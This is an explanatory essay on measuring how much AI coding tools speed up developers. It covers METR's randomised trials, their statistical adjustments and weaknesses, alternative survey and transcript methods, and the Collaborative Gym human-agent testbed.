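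Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, report results from 16 developers and 246 tasks. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). The developers thought AI had cut their time by 20%.

### How a task went through the trial

The researchers looked for regular contributors to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. Participants had worked on their project for five years on average. The projects were about ten years old and averaged 1.1 million lines of code. They included scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, and GHC, the main compiler for the Haskell programming language.

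Each task went through the same steps:

1. The developer wrote down an issue to work on, such as a bug report or a feature request, splitting it up if it looked likely to take more than two hours.
2. The developer forecast how long it would take with AI and how long without.
3. A simulated coin flip allowed or disallowed AI for that issue.
4. The developer did the work, usually while recording the screen.
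5. The developer submitted a pull request, another contributor usually reviewed it, and the developer made any changes the reviewer wanted.
6. The developer reported the time spent before and after the review.

One of these tasks was to fix a function for splitting text into sentences, which treated each exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence. The developer forecast an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The coin flip assigned the task to the no-AI condition, and the developer fixed the function in 24 minutes and did no further work after review.

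When the coin flip allowed AI, developers could use any AI tools they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a chat window, AI autocomplete and an agent that can search and edit files. They mainly used the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid for subscriptions and gave everyone a short training session. When the coin flip disallowed AI, developers had to avoid all generative AI, including autocomplete, but they could still use search engines, some of which have AI built in.

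Defining the tasks before they were randomly assigned helped keep the amount of work comparable, and the usual review helped keep the standard of the finished code roughly equal. The recorded times included only the developers' active work, not the reviewers' time, so three days of waiting for a reviewer followed by 20 minutes of changes added 20 minutes. If AI-assisted code was harder to review, this would have affected the recorded times only through the changes that reviewers asked for.

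METR paid developers $150 an hour, so they had no financial reason to hurry. Becker and colleagues considered paying a bonus for each completed issue instead but feared that developers would break up their issues or lower their standards. The hourly rate was the same with and without AI, so the payment scheme is unlikely to explain a difference in speed between the two.

### Randomising tasks instead of people

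METR randomly decided for each task whether AI was allowed, so every developer worked both with and without it. The trials at Google and Microsoft randomised people or teams instead. Suppose Ana needs 60 minutes for a typical repair and Ben needs 120. If people are randomised and only Ana gets AI, it seems to halve the time even if it has no effect. With eight developers in each group, such differences would partly cancel out, but they could easily hide an effect of 19%. If Ana and Ben each do some repairs with AI and some without, their general speed affects both averages, so a small trial can detect much smaller effects.

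The drawback of randomising by task is that one task can affect another. In *Are developers finally out of a job*, Recht (2025) points out that people get faster with a new tool after using it several times, and slower after several tasks in a row. Statisticians call this interference. The usual analysis of a randomised trial assumes there is none, so the time for a task depends only on whether that task was assigned AI. In a trial like METR's, a developer might use AI on Monday to understand an unfamiliar part of the code and then finish an AI-free task there more quickly on Tuesday, which would make AI look less helpful than it was.

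Developers chose the order of their tasks after learning the result of each coin flip, so tiredness could have biased the results. If they did the AI-free tasks while fresh and left the others for the evening, tiredness would make working with AI look slower than it was. Nobody reported doing this, but Becker and colleagues cannot rule it out. They had told recruits that they would slightly randomise the order, then decided against it. A random order would have fixed the problem but made the working day less natural.

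Randomising people avoids most of this, because each person works under only one condition and has time to settle into one way of working. However, METR (2026) acknowledges that this design has less statistical power and makes it harder to recruit a representative group, since half of the participants have to give up AI for all of their work. In METR's second experiment, asking participants to give up AI for even half of their work became a serious obstacle to recruitment.

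### How 34% became 19%

The trial's main result is the change in completion time, S. Calculated directly from the average times with and without AI, it is a slowdown of 34%. Becker and colleagues instead report 19%, which comes from a regression that takes account of how hard each task was:

log Tᵢ = α + β × AIᵢ + δ × log Fᵢ + εᵢ

Tᵢ is the time that task *i* took, AIᵢ is 1 if the coin flip allowed AI and 0 if it did not, and Fᵢ is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The constant α sets the general level, δ describes how strongly actual times rise with forecasts, and εᵢ is whatever the forecast and the coin flip leave unexplained. That leaves β, the average difference in log time between tasks with and without AI that had the same forecast. To turn it back into a percentage, the researchers calculate

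S = e^β − 1

A small invented example shows why the two methods disagree. Suppose AI makes every task exactly 20% slower, and developers forecast their AI-free times perfectly. They do four tasks:

| Task | AI | Forecast without AI | Actual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Disallowed | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| B | Disallowed | 100 minutes | 100 minutes |
| C | Allowed | 60 minutes | 72 minutes |
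| D | Allowed | 120 minutes | 144 minutes |

Tasks take an average of 80 minutes without AI and 108 with it, a raw slowdown of 35%. But random assignment happened to put the hardest task in the AI group. The regression accounts for this by comparing each task's completion time with its forecast, and recovers the true slowdown of 20%.

Something similar happened in the trial. The 136 tasks with AI allowed had an average AI-free forecast of 116 minutes, compared with 106 minutes for the 110 tasks without AI. A gap of this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.28), but it still inflates the raw ratio. Dividing 1.34 by 116/106 gives about 1.22, so the gap explains most of the difference between the raw ratio and the published figure. The logarithms probably account for much of the rest. The median forecasts in the two groups were almost identical, so the gap in the averages must have come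 mainly from longer tasks, and logarithms give those less weight.

Adjusting for the forecasts does not bias the result, because developers made them before the coin flip and AI could not have affected them. It also removes a lot of noise. The published interval implies that β was about 0.174, with a standard error of about 0.079. The interval for β is therefore

0.174 ± 1.96 × 0.079, or 0.019 to 0.329

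which converts to a slowdown of between 2% and 39%.

Converting β to a percentage assumes that the unexplained variation in time is the same with and without AI. If AI left most tasks unchanged but turned a few short ones into very long ones, the average time would rise by more than e^β − 1. Becker and colleagues checked the regression's errors and found no sign of a serious problem. They also tried four other estimators, including the raw ratio, and found a slowdown with each.

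### What developers and experts expected

Each developer had also predicted the time with AI, and together these predictions implied that AI would save 24% of the time. After the trial, each developer estimated the overall effect, and the average estimate was a 20% saving. The researchers also described the trial to outside experts and paid them for accurate predictions. On average, 34 economists predicted a saving of 39%, and 54 machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

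The developers' predicted times had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they knew fairly well which tasks would be long. They also had some idea of where AI would help, since it did not slow them down on the third of tasks where they expected the largest savings. But they were wrong about the overall effect, and doing the tasks barely changed their minds.

People misjudge AI's effect in both directions. The programmers who built a toy web server for Peng and colleagues underestimated how much time Copilot had saved them. In METR's trial, a participant who maintained a project of about a million lines gave an account that helps explain the error. This developer spent roughly a month of weekends on the tasks, doing about half of them with AI. With AI allowed, investigating slow tests took just over four hours instead of the 30 minutes forecast, and writing a large batch of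 tests took more than four hours instead of the one hour forecast.

The agent's tests kept breaking the project's conventions, so the developer had to check each one and improve the instructions. Sometimes the agent wrote several good tests in a row, then went wrong again, and the developer had to start a new session. The developer found that getting the agent to do the whole job was like a game, and more fun than typing out similar code. Looking back at the notes, the developer did not think using the agent had been faster.

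The same developer also misjudged tasks done without AI, finishing one in six minutes instead of the estimated 20 and another in 90 instead of 60. Nobody knows how long the two four-hour tasks would have taken without AI, so the delay can't be attributed to AI from this account. But it shows how someone can enjoy the work, watch a lot of code appear and lose track of the time spent correcting it.

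The gap between belief and measurement is better established than the slowdown. The measured slowdown is only about two standard errors from zero, but about five from a 20% saving. For this reason, and because the gap seemed more likely to hold elsewhere, METR considered putting it in the headline of its main chart. METR kept the slowdown in the headline because it trusted the measurement and thought leaving the slowdown out would understate what it had found.

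### Where the time went

Becker and colleagues paid people to watch 128 screen recordings and label what the developer was doing, to within about ten seconds. The recordings came to 143 hours, or 29% of all the time spent on the tasks. They removed recordings that were faulty, showed forbidden AI use or differed from the reported time by more than 20%, which left 74.

With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output, reviewing it and sitting idle. One developer admitted to reading Twitter while waiting for the AI. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of the time, and waiting took about 4%. On a task that took 119 minutes instead of 100, that would be roughly 15 minutes. This is less than the 19 extra minutes, even before subtracting any time saved on coding, so prompting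 and idle time must account for some of the slowdown.

These percentages are less reliable than the main result. The labellers started with the shortest recordings, so a task that went badly wrong for hours was less likely to be labelled. Many developers also didn't record small changes after review.

### Possible causes of the slowdown

In the first version of the paper, Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations. They found evidence for five, unclear evidence for nine and evidence against six. A later version adds a tenth unclear one, biased recruitment:

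| Evidence | Possible explanation |
|---|---|
| For | Too much optimism about AI; developers' familiarity with the code; large and complex projects; unreliable AI output; unwritten knowledge that the AI lacks |
| Unclear | Overuse of AI because of the study; unusual tasks; AI leading people to do more than the task required; order of tasks; biased recruitment; choosing ease over speed; poor first submissions; below-average skill with AI; waiting for output; failure to get the best from the models |
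| Against | Unfamiliar editor; breaking the AI rules or not using AI when allowed; unfinished tasks; choice of outcome measure; choice of estimator; outdated models |

Optimism matters because developers could always choose not to use AI. If they had known it was slowing them down, and had cared only about speed, they would have stopped using it, and an average slowdown would have been very unlikely. Another participant, Quentin Anthony, recommends firm limits on time spent with a model, according to The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025). Such a limit would cap the time lost when an attempt fails, even if the developer still expects the next prompt to work.

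For about the later half of the tasks, developers rated their familiarity with the work before the coin flip. AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they knew well and on those they could do without looking anything up. It seemed to help with unfamiliar work. One developer who had never used Git hooks, which run scripts automatically when someone saves a change, thought the task would have taken three hours longer without AI. But another, discussing specialised code that a developer maintains personally, said "there is no way agent mode can do better than me".

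Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the changes that Cursor's AI generated. They often had to tidy up the ones they accepted, and 56% said they often made major edits. One developer lost at least an hour trying to solve an issue with AI before deleting the result and starting again by hand. Some errors occurred because the AI lacked knowledge that nobody had written down, such as which odd-looking line had to stay because old data depended on it.

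METR's *Research Update* (2025) supports this explanation with a test of agents working alone on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents often wrote code that worked, but a developer could not have used it as it stood because of inadequate tests, poor formatting or low general quality. An automatic benchmark that only runs the code would pass much of this work. This may explain why models in early 2025 did well on such benchmarks but still slowed these developers down.

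These explanations are less well supported than the slowdown itself, because the trial randomised access to AI but not familiarity, project size or optimism. Each depends on interviews or on splitting 246 tasks into smaller groups, and anyone who tries 21 explanations is likely to find a few that seem to fit by chance. Becker and colleagues call this analysis speculative.

### How well the criticisms hold up

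The trial had only 16 developers, and one completed 28 tasks while another completed two. Still, an estimated 75% of the developers were slower with AI, so the average slowdown does not depend on one or two people. The published interval treats each task as independent evidence. Becker and colleagues got similar intervals when they allowed for similarities among each developer's tasks, but a somewhat wider one when they repeatedly resampled the developers and then each developer's tasks. The published interval starts at a slowdown of only 2%, so the wider one may well include zero. The trial is therefore stronger evidence about these 16 people than about experienced open-source developers in general.

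The researchers also recruited some participants through their own professional networks, and people who relied heavily on AI may have been less willing to join. One participant said afterwards that they would probably not take part again because they did not want to do half their work without AI.

Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, and this became one of the most popular objections to the trial. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI tools, suspected that most of them were still early in a steep learning curve. He pointed to the one developer who had reported more than 50 hours of Cursor experience and had worked faster with AI. After the paper came out, a second developer, whom AI had slowed down, corrected their reported experience to more than 100 hours. Including that developer changes the estimated time saving for experienced users from about 25% to roughly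 zero.

Other evidence also counts against a short learning curve. Developers who had used Cursor before were slowed down about as much as those who hadn't. The slowdown also stayed similar when the researchers excluded up to the first eight of each developer's AI-allowed tasks. Nate Rush, one of the lead researchers, replied to Willison that some earlier trials had found time savings among people with no more experience of their tools than these developers had. He accepted that some skills might take hundreds of hours to learn, which this trial could not test.

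Rush also raised the concern that someone who has relied on AI for a year may have become slower without it. A trial of such heavy users would then find a larger time saving from AI, but only because the human-alone baseline had got worse.

The result could also be biased because developers reported their own times. To check, Becker and colleagues repeated the analysis using the length of the screen recordings and found a slowdown of 25%, compared with 24% from the reported times for the same tasks. The developers believed that AI was saving them time, so any unconscious bias in their reports would probably have made the slowdown look smaller.

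About a tenth of the tasks had not been through review when the trial ended, so the researchers estimated their post-review time using the average for other tasks in the same condition. They then tried extreme alternatives, adding an hour to every unreviewed task in one condition and nothing in the other. The estimated slowdown stayed between 14% and 23%.

Unfinished tasks could cause a worse distortion if developers gave up on hard ones when they had no AI. Developers did not finish seven AI-free tasks and six AI-allowed ones. Among those who had none of these unfinished tasks, the slowdown was 21%. Developers deliberately dropped another 24 tasks, most often because the work turned out to be too hard. They told the researchers that the coin flip had not influenced those decisions, and the researchers found no pattern when they checked the tasks by hand.

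The developers knew when they were using AI, so knowing that they were in a study may have changed how they worked. They mostly followed the rules, using AI in three of the 54 recordings where it was disallowed. They did not prompt a model in 16.4% of the recordings where it was allowed. The researchers had removed one developer from the trial for widespread cheating.

Overuse of AI is harder to dismiss as a cause of the slowdown. The instructions were to use AI only as much as seemed helpful, but several developers said that being in the study sometimes led them to use it unproductively. Those who said they were experimenting with AI or using it as much as possible slowed down more than those who said they used it as they normally would. Becker and colleagues do not consider the difference clear, and with so few people it could be due to chance. Part of the 19% slowdown may still come from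 people trying to give the AI a fair test.

Developers may have taken longer with AI partly because they produced better work. They wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work when they had AI, though this could be chance (p = 0.16). If AI led them to add features or documentation they would otherwise have skipped, the trial measured the extra time but not the value of what they added. However, developers who said that AI had expanded their tasks were slowed down less than the others, the opposite of what we would expect if extra work explained the slowdown. The researchers saw no obvious difference in the quality of the pull requests. Changes after review took an average of 15 minutes with AI and nine without, a difference that was not statistically significant.

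After the trial, 69% of the developers continued to use Cursor. They may have wrongly believed that it saved them time, but several also said that AI made the work easier, so some may have knowingly accepted slower work because it took less effort. An employer paying by the hour and a volunteer working at the weekend could reasonably disagree about whether easier work is worth taking 19% longer.

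### Where the result applies

The trial's setting limits where its result applies but does not make the result wrong. The developers knew their code unusually well, and their mature projects had strict standards that a small new application would not need. Becker and colleagues say their findings are compatible with large time savings on new projects or in unfamiliar code. Even within this group, AI appeared to help some developers and speed up some kinds of task.

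The tasks also left out work such as reviewing other people's code and discussing designs, and they were smaller than the developers' usual ones because the researchers had asked for pieces of two hours or less. It is unclear which way this affects the estimate, since small, well-defined tasks should suit both an AI and an expert. At least one participant held back important or daunting tasks for fear of having to do them without AI, and those may have been the tasks where AI would have helped most.

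Developers did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, when Cursor's agent mode was new and Claude Code, a command-line tool, had just been released as a preview. Participants typically worked with a single agent, so the trial hardly measured the effect of giving separate jobs to several agents and reviewing the results. Becker and colleagues expected faster, more reliable models to speed up developers even in the trial's setting, and by February 2026 METR thought AI was probably helping developers more than it had in early 2025.

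## When people will not work without AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 to see whether newer AI tools still slowed developers down. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report that the results were unreliable, mainly because more developers now refused to do half of their work without AI.

As before, a coin flip decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Ten of the original 16 developers returned, and METR recruited 47 others from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. The 57 developers worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories, where projects store their code online. METR paid them $50 an hour, down from $150. By then, many open-source developers had started using agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which can carry out a whole job from a written request.

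| Developers | Change in completion time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 trial, all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second experiment, 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second experiment, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR's two later figures, −18% and −4%, are changes in completion time, so the negative values mean that tasks took less time with AI. METR labels these figures "speedup", although a negative speedup would literally mean a slowdown.

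Both of the later intervals include zero, so neither result alone is firm evidence that AI saved time. The difference between +19% and −18% is harder to attribute to chance. If the intervals for these two estimates are 95% intervals and the samples are independent, the difference is a little over two standard errors. But the first estimate includes six developers who did not return, and pay, tools and the choice of tasks had also changed, so the difference doesn't measure how much the tools had improved.

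### Work that never reached the coin flip

One developer from the first trial felt torn about the invitation to return. They wanted to help update the data but added, "I really like using AI!" METR thinks developers chose not to take part mainly because they expected more from AI than before, although the pay cut probably contributed. The experiment therefore leaves out the developers who expected the most from AI. If their expectations were even roughly right, the measured time saving is too small.

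Of the developers who did take part, between 30% and 50% told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided any issue that would take 20 hours by hand but only two with AI. Another compared doing too much work without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

An invented case shows how much this can matter. Suppose a developer has 100 equally long tasks. AI saves 5% of the time on 70 of them and 60% on the other 30. The true average saving is

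(70 × 5% + 30 × 60%) ÷ 100 = 21.5%

If the developer withholds the 30 tasks where AI helps most, the measured saving is 5%. If the developer withholds only 15 of them, it is about 14.7%. A larger study would not fix this selection effect, because ten thousand tasks chosen in the same way would only give a more precise estimate of 5%. The coin flip still makes a fair comparison among the tasks the developer includes, but those tasks no longer represent the developer's work.

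METR argues that the bias is limited because the selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks. This is only partly reassuring, because in the invented example, withholding 30% of the tasks hides more than three quarters of the saving.

### Whether developers withheld the right tasks

The argument that the estimate is too low depends on developers being able to tell where AI will help them. The 2025 trial gave mixed evidence on this, since developers were wrong about the overall effect but had some idea of which tasks suited AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an independent reanalysis of the second experiment's data, also suggests that developers have some idea of which tasks suit AI. It estimates that AI saved 6% of the time across the whole sample, with savings of 12% on tasks where developers had predicted,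 before the coin flip, that AI would save them at least an hour, and 5% on the rest.

The difference fits METR's account but supports it only weakly. TFD tried several ways of dividing the tasks, leaned towards a cut-off that made the difference larger, and did not calculate how much of the difference could be due to chance. Also, AI can save an hour only on tasks that would take more than an hour without it, so the division partly separates long tasks from short ones.

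TFD also estimated a separate effect for each developer, and the largest saving was 25%. To estimate the effect of selection roughly, TFD assumed that half of the relevant work was missing and that this half resembled the work in the sample where AI helped most. The overall saving then came to about 20%. TFD acknowledges that no such calculation can correct for the selection, because nobody has data on the missing work. That work may have been quite unlike anything in the sample. Cutting 20 hours to two is a saving of 90%, far more than any developer's average saving in the experiment, but the 20 hours was one developer's guess.

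### What went wrong after the coin flip

Some developers were less likely to finish a task when the coin flip assigned it to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. This is a more basic problem than withholding tasks in advance, because it makes the two groups of finished tasks different. Suppose each group has five one-hour tasks and five three-hour tasks, and AI has no effect on speed. Both groups should average two hours per task. If people without AI give up on two of the three-hour tasks, the average for their finished tasks falls to 1.75 hours, and AI appears to make work 14% slower.

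The usual adjustment for forecast time removes some of this bias, but only if the developer foresaw that the abandoned tasks would be long. An evaluator can also follow up every randomized task and record how long the developer worked on it before giving up. In the 2025 trial, almost as many tasks were left unfinished with AI as without it, so the problem hardly arose.

Developers also reported that the finished work differed in quality, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. This could raise or lower the estimate, depending on whether the work done with AI was better or worse.

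Agents also made it hard to measure how long a task took, because developers often worked on something unrelated while an agent was running. Suppose a developer sets agents to work on three tasks at nine o'clock and has finished all three by ten. Recording an hour for each would count one hour of work as three and hide most of the benefit of AI. Recording 20 minutes for each gives the right total, but one task may have taken nearly all of her attention. Counting only the minutes she spent typing to each agent leaves out the time she spent remembering where she was after each switch, which overstates the benefit of AI.

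METR considered this a smaller problem than the missing developers and tasks, but running several agents at once has become more common since. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once by mid-October 2026, and more than a tenth were running at least 16. For people who work like this, an evaluator would do better to time a whole batch of tasks together. For example, the evaluator could give each person the same ten repairs to do with or without AI, in any order and with as many agents as they like if they have AI, and measure the hours until all ten are done.

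METR concludes that its estimate is probably a lower bound on how much AI was helping, and its *Progress Report* (2026) calls the trial method "now unreliable". The lower bound is a reasonable conclusion, because the missing people, the withheld tasks and probably the unfinished ones all make the saving look too small. It is still a judgement, because differences in quality and timekeeping can make the saving look too large, and with intervals this wide, chance could have done the same.

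### Making it easier to say yes

METR lists several ways to continue the research. The closest to the original trial is a shorter, more intensive experiment, possibly with higher pay. Someone who would refuse to give up AI for months might agree to a week, and researchers could more easily check that participants submit and finish all their tasks. But a week is too short for large projects, which may be where agents now save the most time. People might also postpone the work they most want AI for until the week is over, which would bring back the selection effect.

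Raising pay also has limits. At $150 an hour, a task that takes two hours with AI and 20 hours without it would cost the researchers $300 if the coin flip allows AI and $3,000 if it doesn't. As the tools improve, each result without AI costs more, so METR expects that trials may become increasingly expensive.

Randomising developers instead of tasks removes most of the reason for holding back particular tasks, since everyone knows in advance whether they will have AI. It also suits people who run several agents, because the evaluator can compare whole weeks of work. But it makes refusals a bigger problem, and if people sign up and then leave when they learn they won't have AI, the two groups will no longer be comparable.

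### Giving everyone the same task

If the researchers choose the task, participants can't hold back the tasks they most want AI for. The task is also the same with and without AI, and one set of tests can check everyone's work. But the result depends heavily on which task the researchers pick. Copilot's 56% time saving on the toy web server was little evidence of how it would affect work on a mature codebase. Participants in the group without AI would also still have to agree to work without it.

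METR has since tried a version with no such group. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026), participants each had eight hours of active human time to make a script run faster. The script was for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, both made by Anthropic. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so METR estimates a 1.8-fold speed-up (8 divided by 4.4).

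This design avoids several of the faults. Nobody has to give up AI, so the people most attached to it have less reason to refuse. The researchers count only the person's active hours, which leaves out time when only the agent is working. The script's speed gives a score at every moment, so the comparison doesn't depend on who finishes.

The design has no human-alone baseline, so it can compare the two models but can't measure the uplift from either. The result also comes from a pilot with a single task, making a script faster, where an agent can measure its progress after every change. A newer model might have a much smaller advantage on a task without such feedback.

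### Estimating the missing baseline

Researchers can also let people work as they like and estimate how long the same work would have taken them without AI. METR (2026) tried this with 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced with Claude Code in January 2026. A language model read a shortened version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the successful parts without AI.

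To measure the time actually spent, the researcher divided each day into ten-minute windows and counted those in which the person typed at least one message. A window counted once even if the person was writing to several agents, so parallel work did not inflate the total. Dividing the first time by this total gives a time savings factor, which ranged from about 1.5 to about 13 depending on the person. The employee with the highest factor had at least 2.3 main agents running on average, and the others had between 1.05 and 1.52. Data from seven people can't show that running more agents caused the larger savings, but the pattern suggests that a trial in which developers do one task at a time could miss part of the benefit of agents.

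METR treats these factors as a soft upper limit on the staff's actual productivity gain, with good reason. The language model's estimates take the place of a control group, and METR could check them against only 34 human estimates. They typically differed from those by a factor of two or three and were usually too high. Several staff members also estimated their own time savings for a few days, and every estimate was below the calculated one. However, these staff members knew METR's earlier results well, so they may have been unusually cautious.

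People also use AI for tasks they would not otherwise do. METR looked at eight of one employee's pull requests and found that about three and a half would not have happened without AI. Those accounted for about 47% of the estimated time all eight would have taken without AI. Counting all of those hours as time saved would be misleading, since nobody would have spent them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, makes the same point about its estimates of the effort behind engineers' code, because without AI the engineers would have built less or something different.

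Transcripts also leave out the hours when people aren't using the agent. Someone who spends four hours coding at four times their usual speed and four hours in meetings does what would have taken 20 hours without the agent. That is a speedup of 2.5 over the whole day, but the transcripts alone would show a speedup of four.

When even transcripts are unavailable, researchers may count output instead. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, starts from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If researchers spend half their time on code, a standard economic model gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8. A more detailed version of the model gives 1.8 to 2.1 if AI code is 1.83 times as wordy as human code. The 1.83 is Kwa's own "sketchy" central estimate from METR's 2025 trial, so the result depends largely on a number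 that nobody has measured well.

### Faster work and more valuable work

METR's other main alternative is to ask people how much AI helps them, which requires deciding what "helps" should mean. People with agents do their old work faster but also take on different work, as some developers in the second experiment said they had. METR (2026) therefore distinguishes three kinds of uplift. Uplift on old tasks is how much faster people now do the work they would have done without AI. Uplift on new tasks is how much faster they do the work they choose when they have AI. Uplift in value is how much more their whole output is worth.

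In METR's example, an engineer completes four documents and four pull requests in an eight-hour day, spending an hour on each. AI halves the time for a pull request, so she now completes four documents and eight pull requests. Her original tasks would take six hours with AI instead of eight, an uplift of 33% (8 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.33). Her new tasks would have taken 12 hours without AI, an uplift of 50% (12 ÷ 8 = 1.5). If the value of her day is the square root of (documents × pull requests), it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or by 41%.

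The three measures differ more as AI gets better at some tasks than others. If a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, the same method gives 67% for old tasks, 124% for value and 200% for new tasks. Value lies between the other two as long as people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time accordingly. The 2025 developers did not know this, so value may fall outside that range in practice. METR calls low-value jobs that people do only because AI has made them quick "Cadillac tasks".

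The developers in METR's trials chose their tasks knowing they might or might not have AI. Their lists therefore probably fall somewhere between old and new tasks, so it is hard to tell which kind of uplift the −18% and −4% figures estimate.

In a survey published in May 2026, METR asked about speed and value separately. Between February and April, 349 technical workers answered, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. For speed, METR asked how long their tasks would have taken without AI, and the median answer was three times as long.

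In three other questions about value, respondents estimated how many months it would have taken them without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of themselves without AI the team would need to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value would have remained without AI. The medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, well below the figure for speed, as METR had expected.

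METR was surprised that the gap wasn't larger. If someone spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and AI speeds up nothing else, the week's speed uplift is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9, even though the website may be worth very little. Perhaps few people spend that much time on such projects, or respondents found value hard to think about and partly answered in terms of speed. Answers to the first and last value questions should also have matched, since needing twice as long means producing half as much in the same time, but they differed noticeably.

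A survey can include people who would never join a trial, so it avoids the worst fault of the second experiment. But METR's survey had its own selection problem, because only about 2% of the people emailed responded, and they may have had unusually strong views on AI. Asking about value also doesn't stop people from misjudging themselves. Looking back to March 2025, respondents gave a median estimate that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable. That is close to what people believed at the time, but METR's trial, which studied different people, measured a slowdown in the same period.

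METR examined the seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It found public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. They may have learned from the 2025 result to discount their impressions, perhaps too much. METR recommends that AI companies ask managers and productivity researchers instead of individual workers. This seems sensible, although nobody has yet checked the managers' and researchers' answers against a trial.

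The same difficulty appears on a larger scale inside Anthropic. Staff using its most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which included this figure, also found that the company's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. A company's progress depends on computing power and organisation as well as on how much each person gets done, so using the 12 to measure the company's acceleration would have been far off. Even the 1.9 comes from comparing two periods without a control group, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

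Researchers have also asked what people would sacrifice to keep their tools. METR's median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for one month. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's researchers said they would give up a median of 40% of their team's headcount, or in a separate question 30% of its computing power, to keep coding agents for three months. Nobody had to give anything up, so these answers are easy to exaggerate.

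METR would like to repeat its question and, with some probability, actually take away people's access to AI for a month. An evaluator could do this by asking each person the lowest payment they would accept for losing AI, drawing a random offer for each person, and paying those whose offer exceeded their price to work without it. Chance would decide who worked without AI among people who named the same price, which would restore a control group for everyone whose price the researchers could afford. The people who asked for more would still be missing from the comparison, but the evaluator would know how many there were.

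## Testbeds where people and agents share a task

When people refuse to give up AI for their own work, an evaluator can instead assign them tasks in a testbed. A testbed is a shared software environment that records the actions and results of the people and agents working in it. Everyone has the same tools, so the evaluator can replace or remove the agent without changing anything else. The recordings also show how the person and the agent divided the work.

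The RealHumanEval coding study used a simple testbed, a website where the AI could only suggest code or answer messages. An agent can also search, run code and edit documents by itself, so a testbed for agents has to let a person and an agent change the same work, sometimes at the same time.

### How Collaborative Gym works

*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) is an open-source testbed with three tasks: planning a trip, analysing tables of data, and writing the section of a research paper that surveys related work. In every task, the person and the agent share a text editor, where they put the final result. In the data task, they also share the tables and a notebook in which either can run code. In the writing task, they share a library of papers, but each has a private search window.

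Every action, whoever takes it, goes through the same function:

observation, reward, done, private = step(role, action)

The role identifies who acted. The function returns the new state of the workspace, any score, whether the task is over, and whether the change is private to whoever made it. To add a task, a researcher mainly has to define its tools, its opening instructions and what each party can see.

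Both parties can use the task's tools, send a message or wait, and they don't take turns. A person can watch the screen and step in at any time, but a language model does nothing until a program calls it, so the testbed sends notifications. It notifies both parties when the shared workspace changes or when nothing has happened for a set time. It notifies only one party when just its private part of the workspace changes, and it notifies the recipients of a new message.

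In one recorded session, a user wanted a week in London. The agent ran nine searches, the user ran two, and the agent wrote a first draft of the plan in the editor. The user then asked for a business-class flight with a flat bed. The agent updated the plan and sent two nearly identical messages in a row asking for comments. The user replied that the seven days had to include the travel. Later the user edited the plan directly and ended the session.

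Shao and colleagues tested three kinds of agent. An autonomous agent works from the opening request and can't send messages. A collaborative agent has the same tools and can also send messages and wait. A third version adds what they call situational planning, in which after each notification the model first decides whether to act, send a message or do nothing, and then works out the details.

In the testbed's real condition, people use a web application with live search tools. In the simulated condition, GPT-4o plays the user and the search tools read from fixed databases. The simulated condition has 102 trips to plan, 100 writing tasks and 110 data tasks.

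Four measures cover the result and the process. Delivery is the share of sessions that produce a result, and quality is the score of those results, from 0 to 1. Initiative is how evenly the user and the agent led the work, and satisfaction is the user's rating of the collaboration out of 5.

### What the real users preferred

In the real condition, 99 people completed 150 sessions, 50 for each task, with a GPT-4o agent that used situational planning. Shao and colleagues looked for people who had a trip to plan, data to analyse or a literature survey to write, and added freelancers and online workers with relevant skills. Afterwards, each user compared the team's result with one an autonomous agent had produced from the opening request.

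| Task | Users who preferred the team's result | 95% confidence interval | Satisfaction | Initiative balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planning | 86% | 76% to 96% | 3.78 | 0.88 |
| Data analysis | 74% | 62% to 86% | 4.06 | 0.74 |
| Related work | 66% | 53% to 79% | 3.06 | 0.63 |

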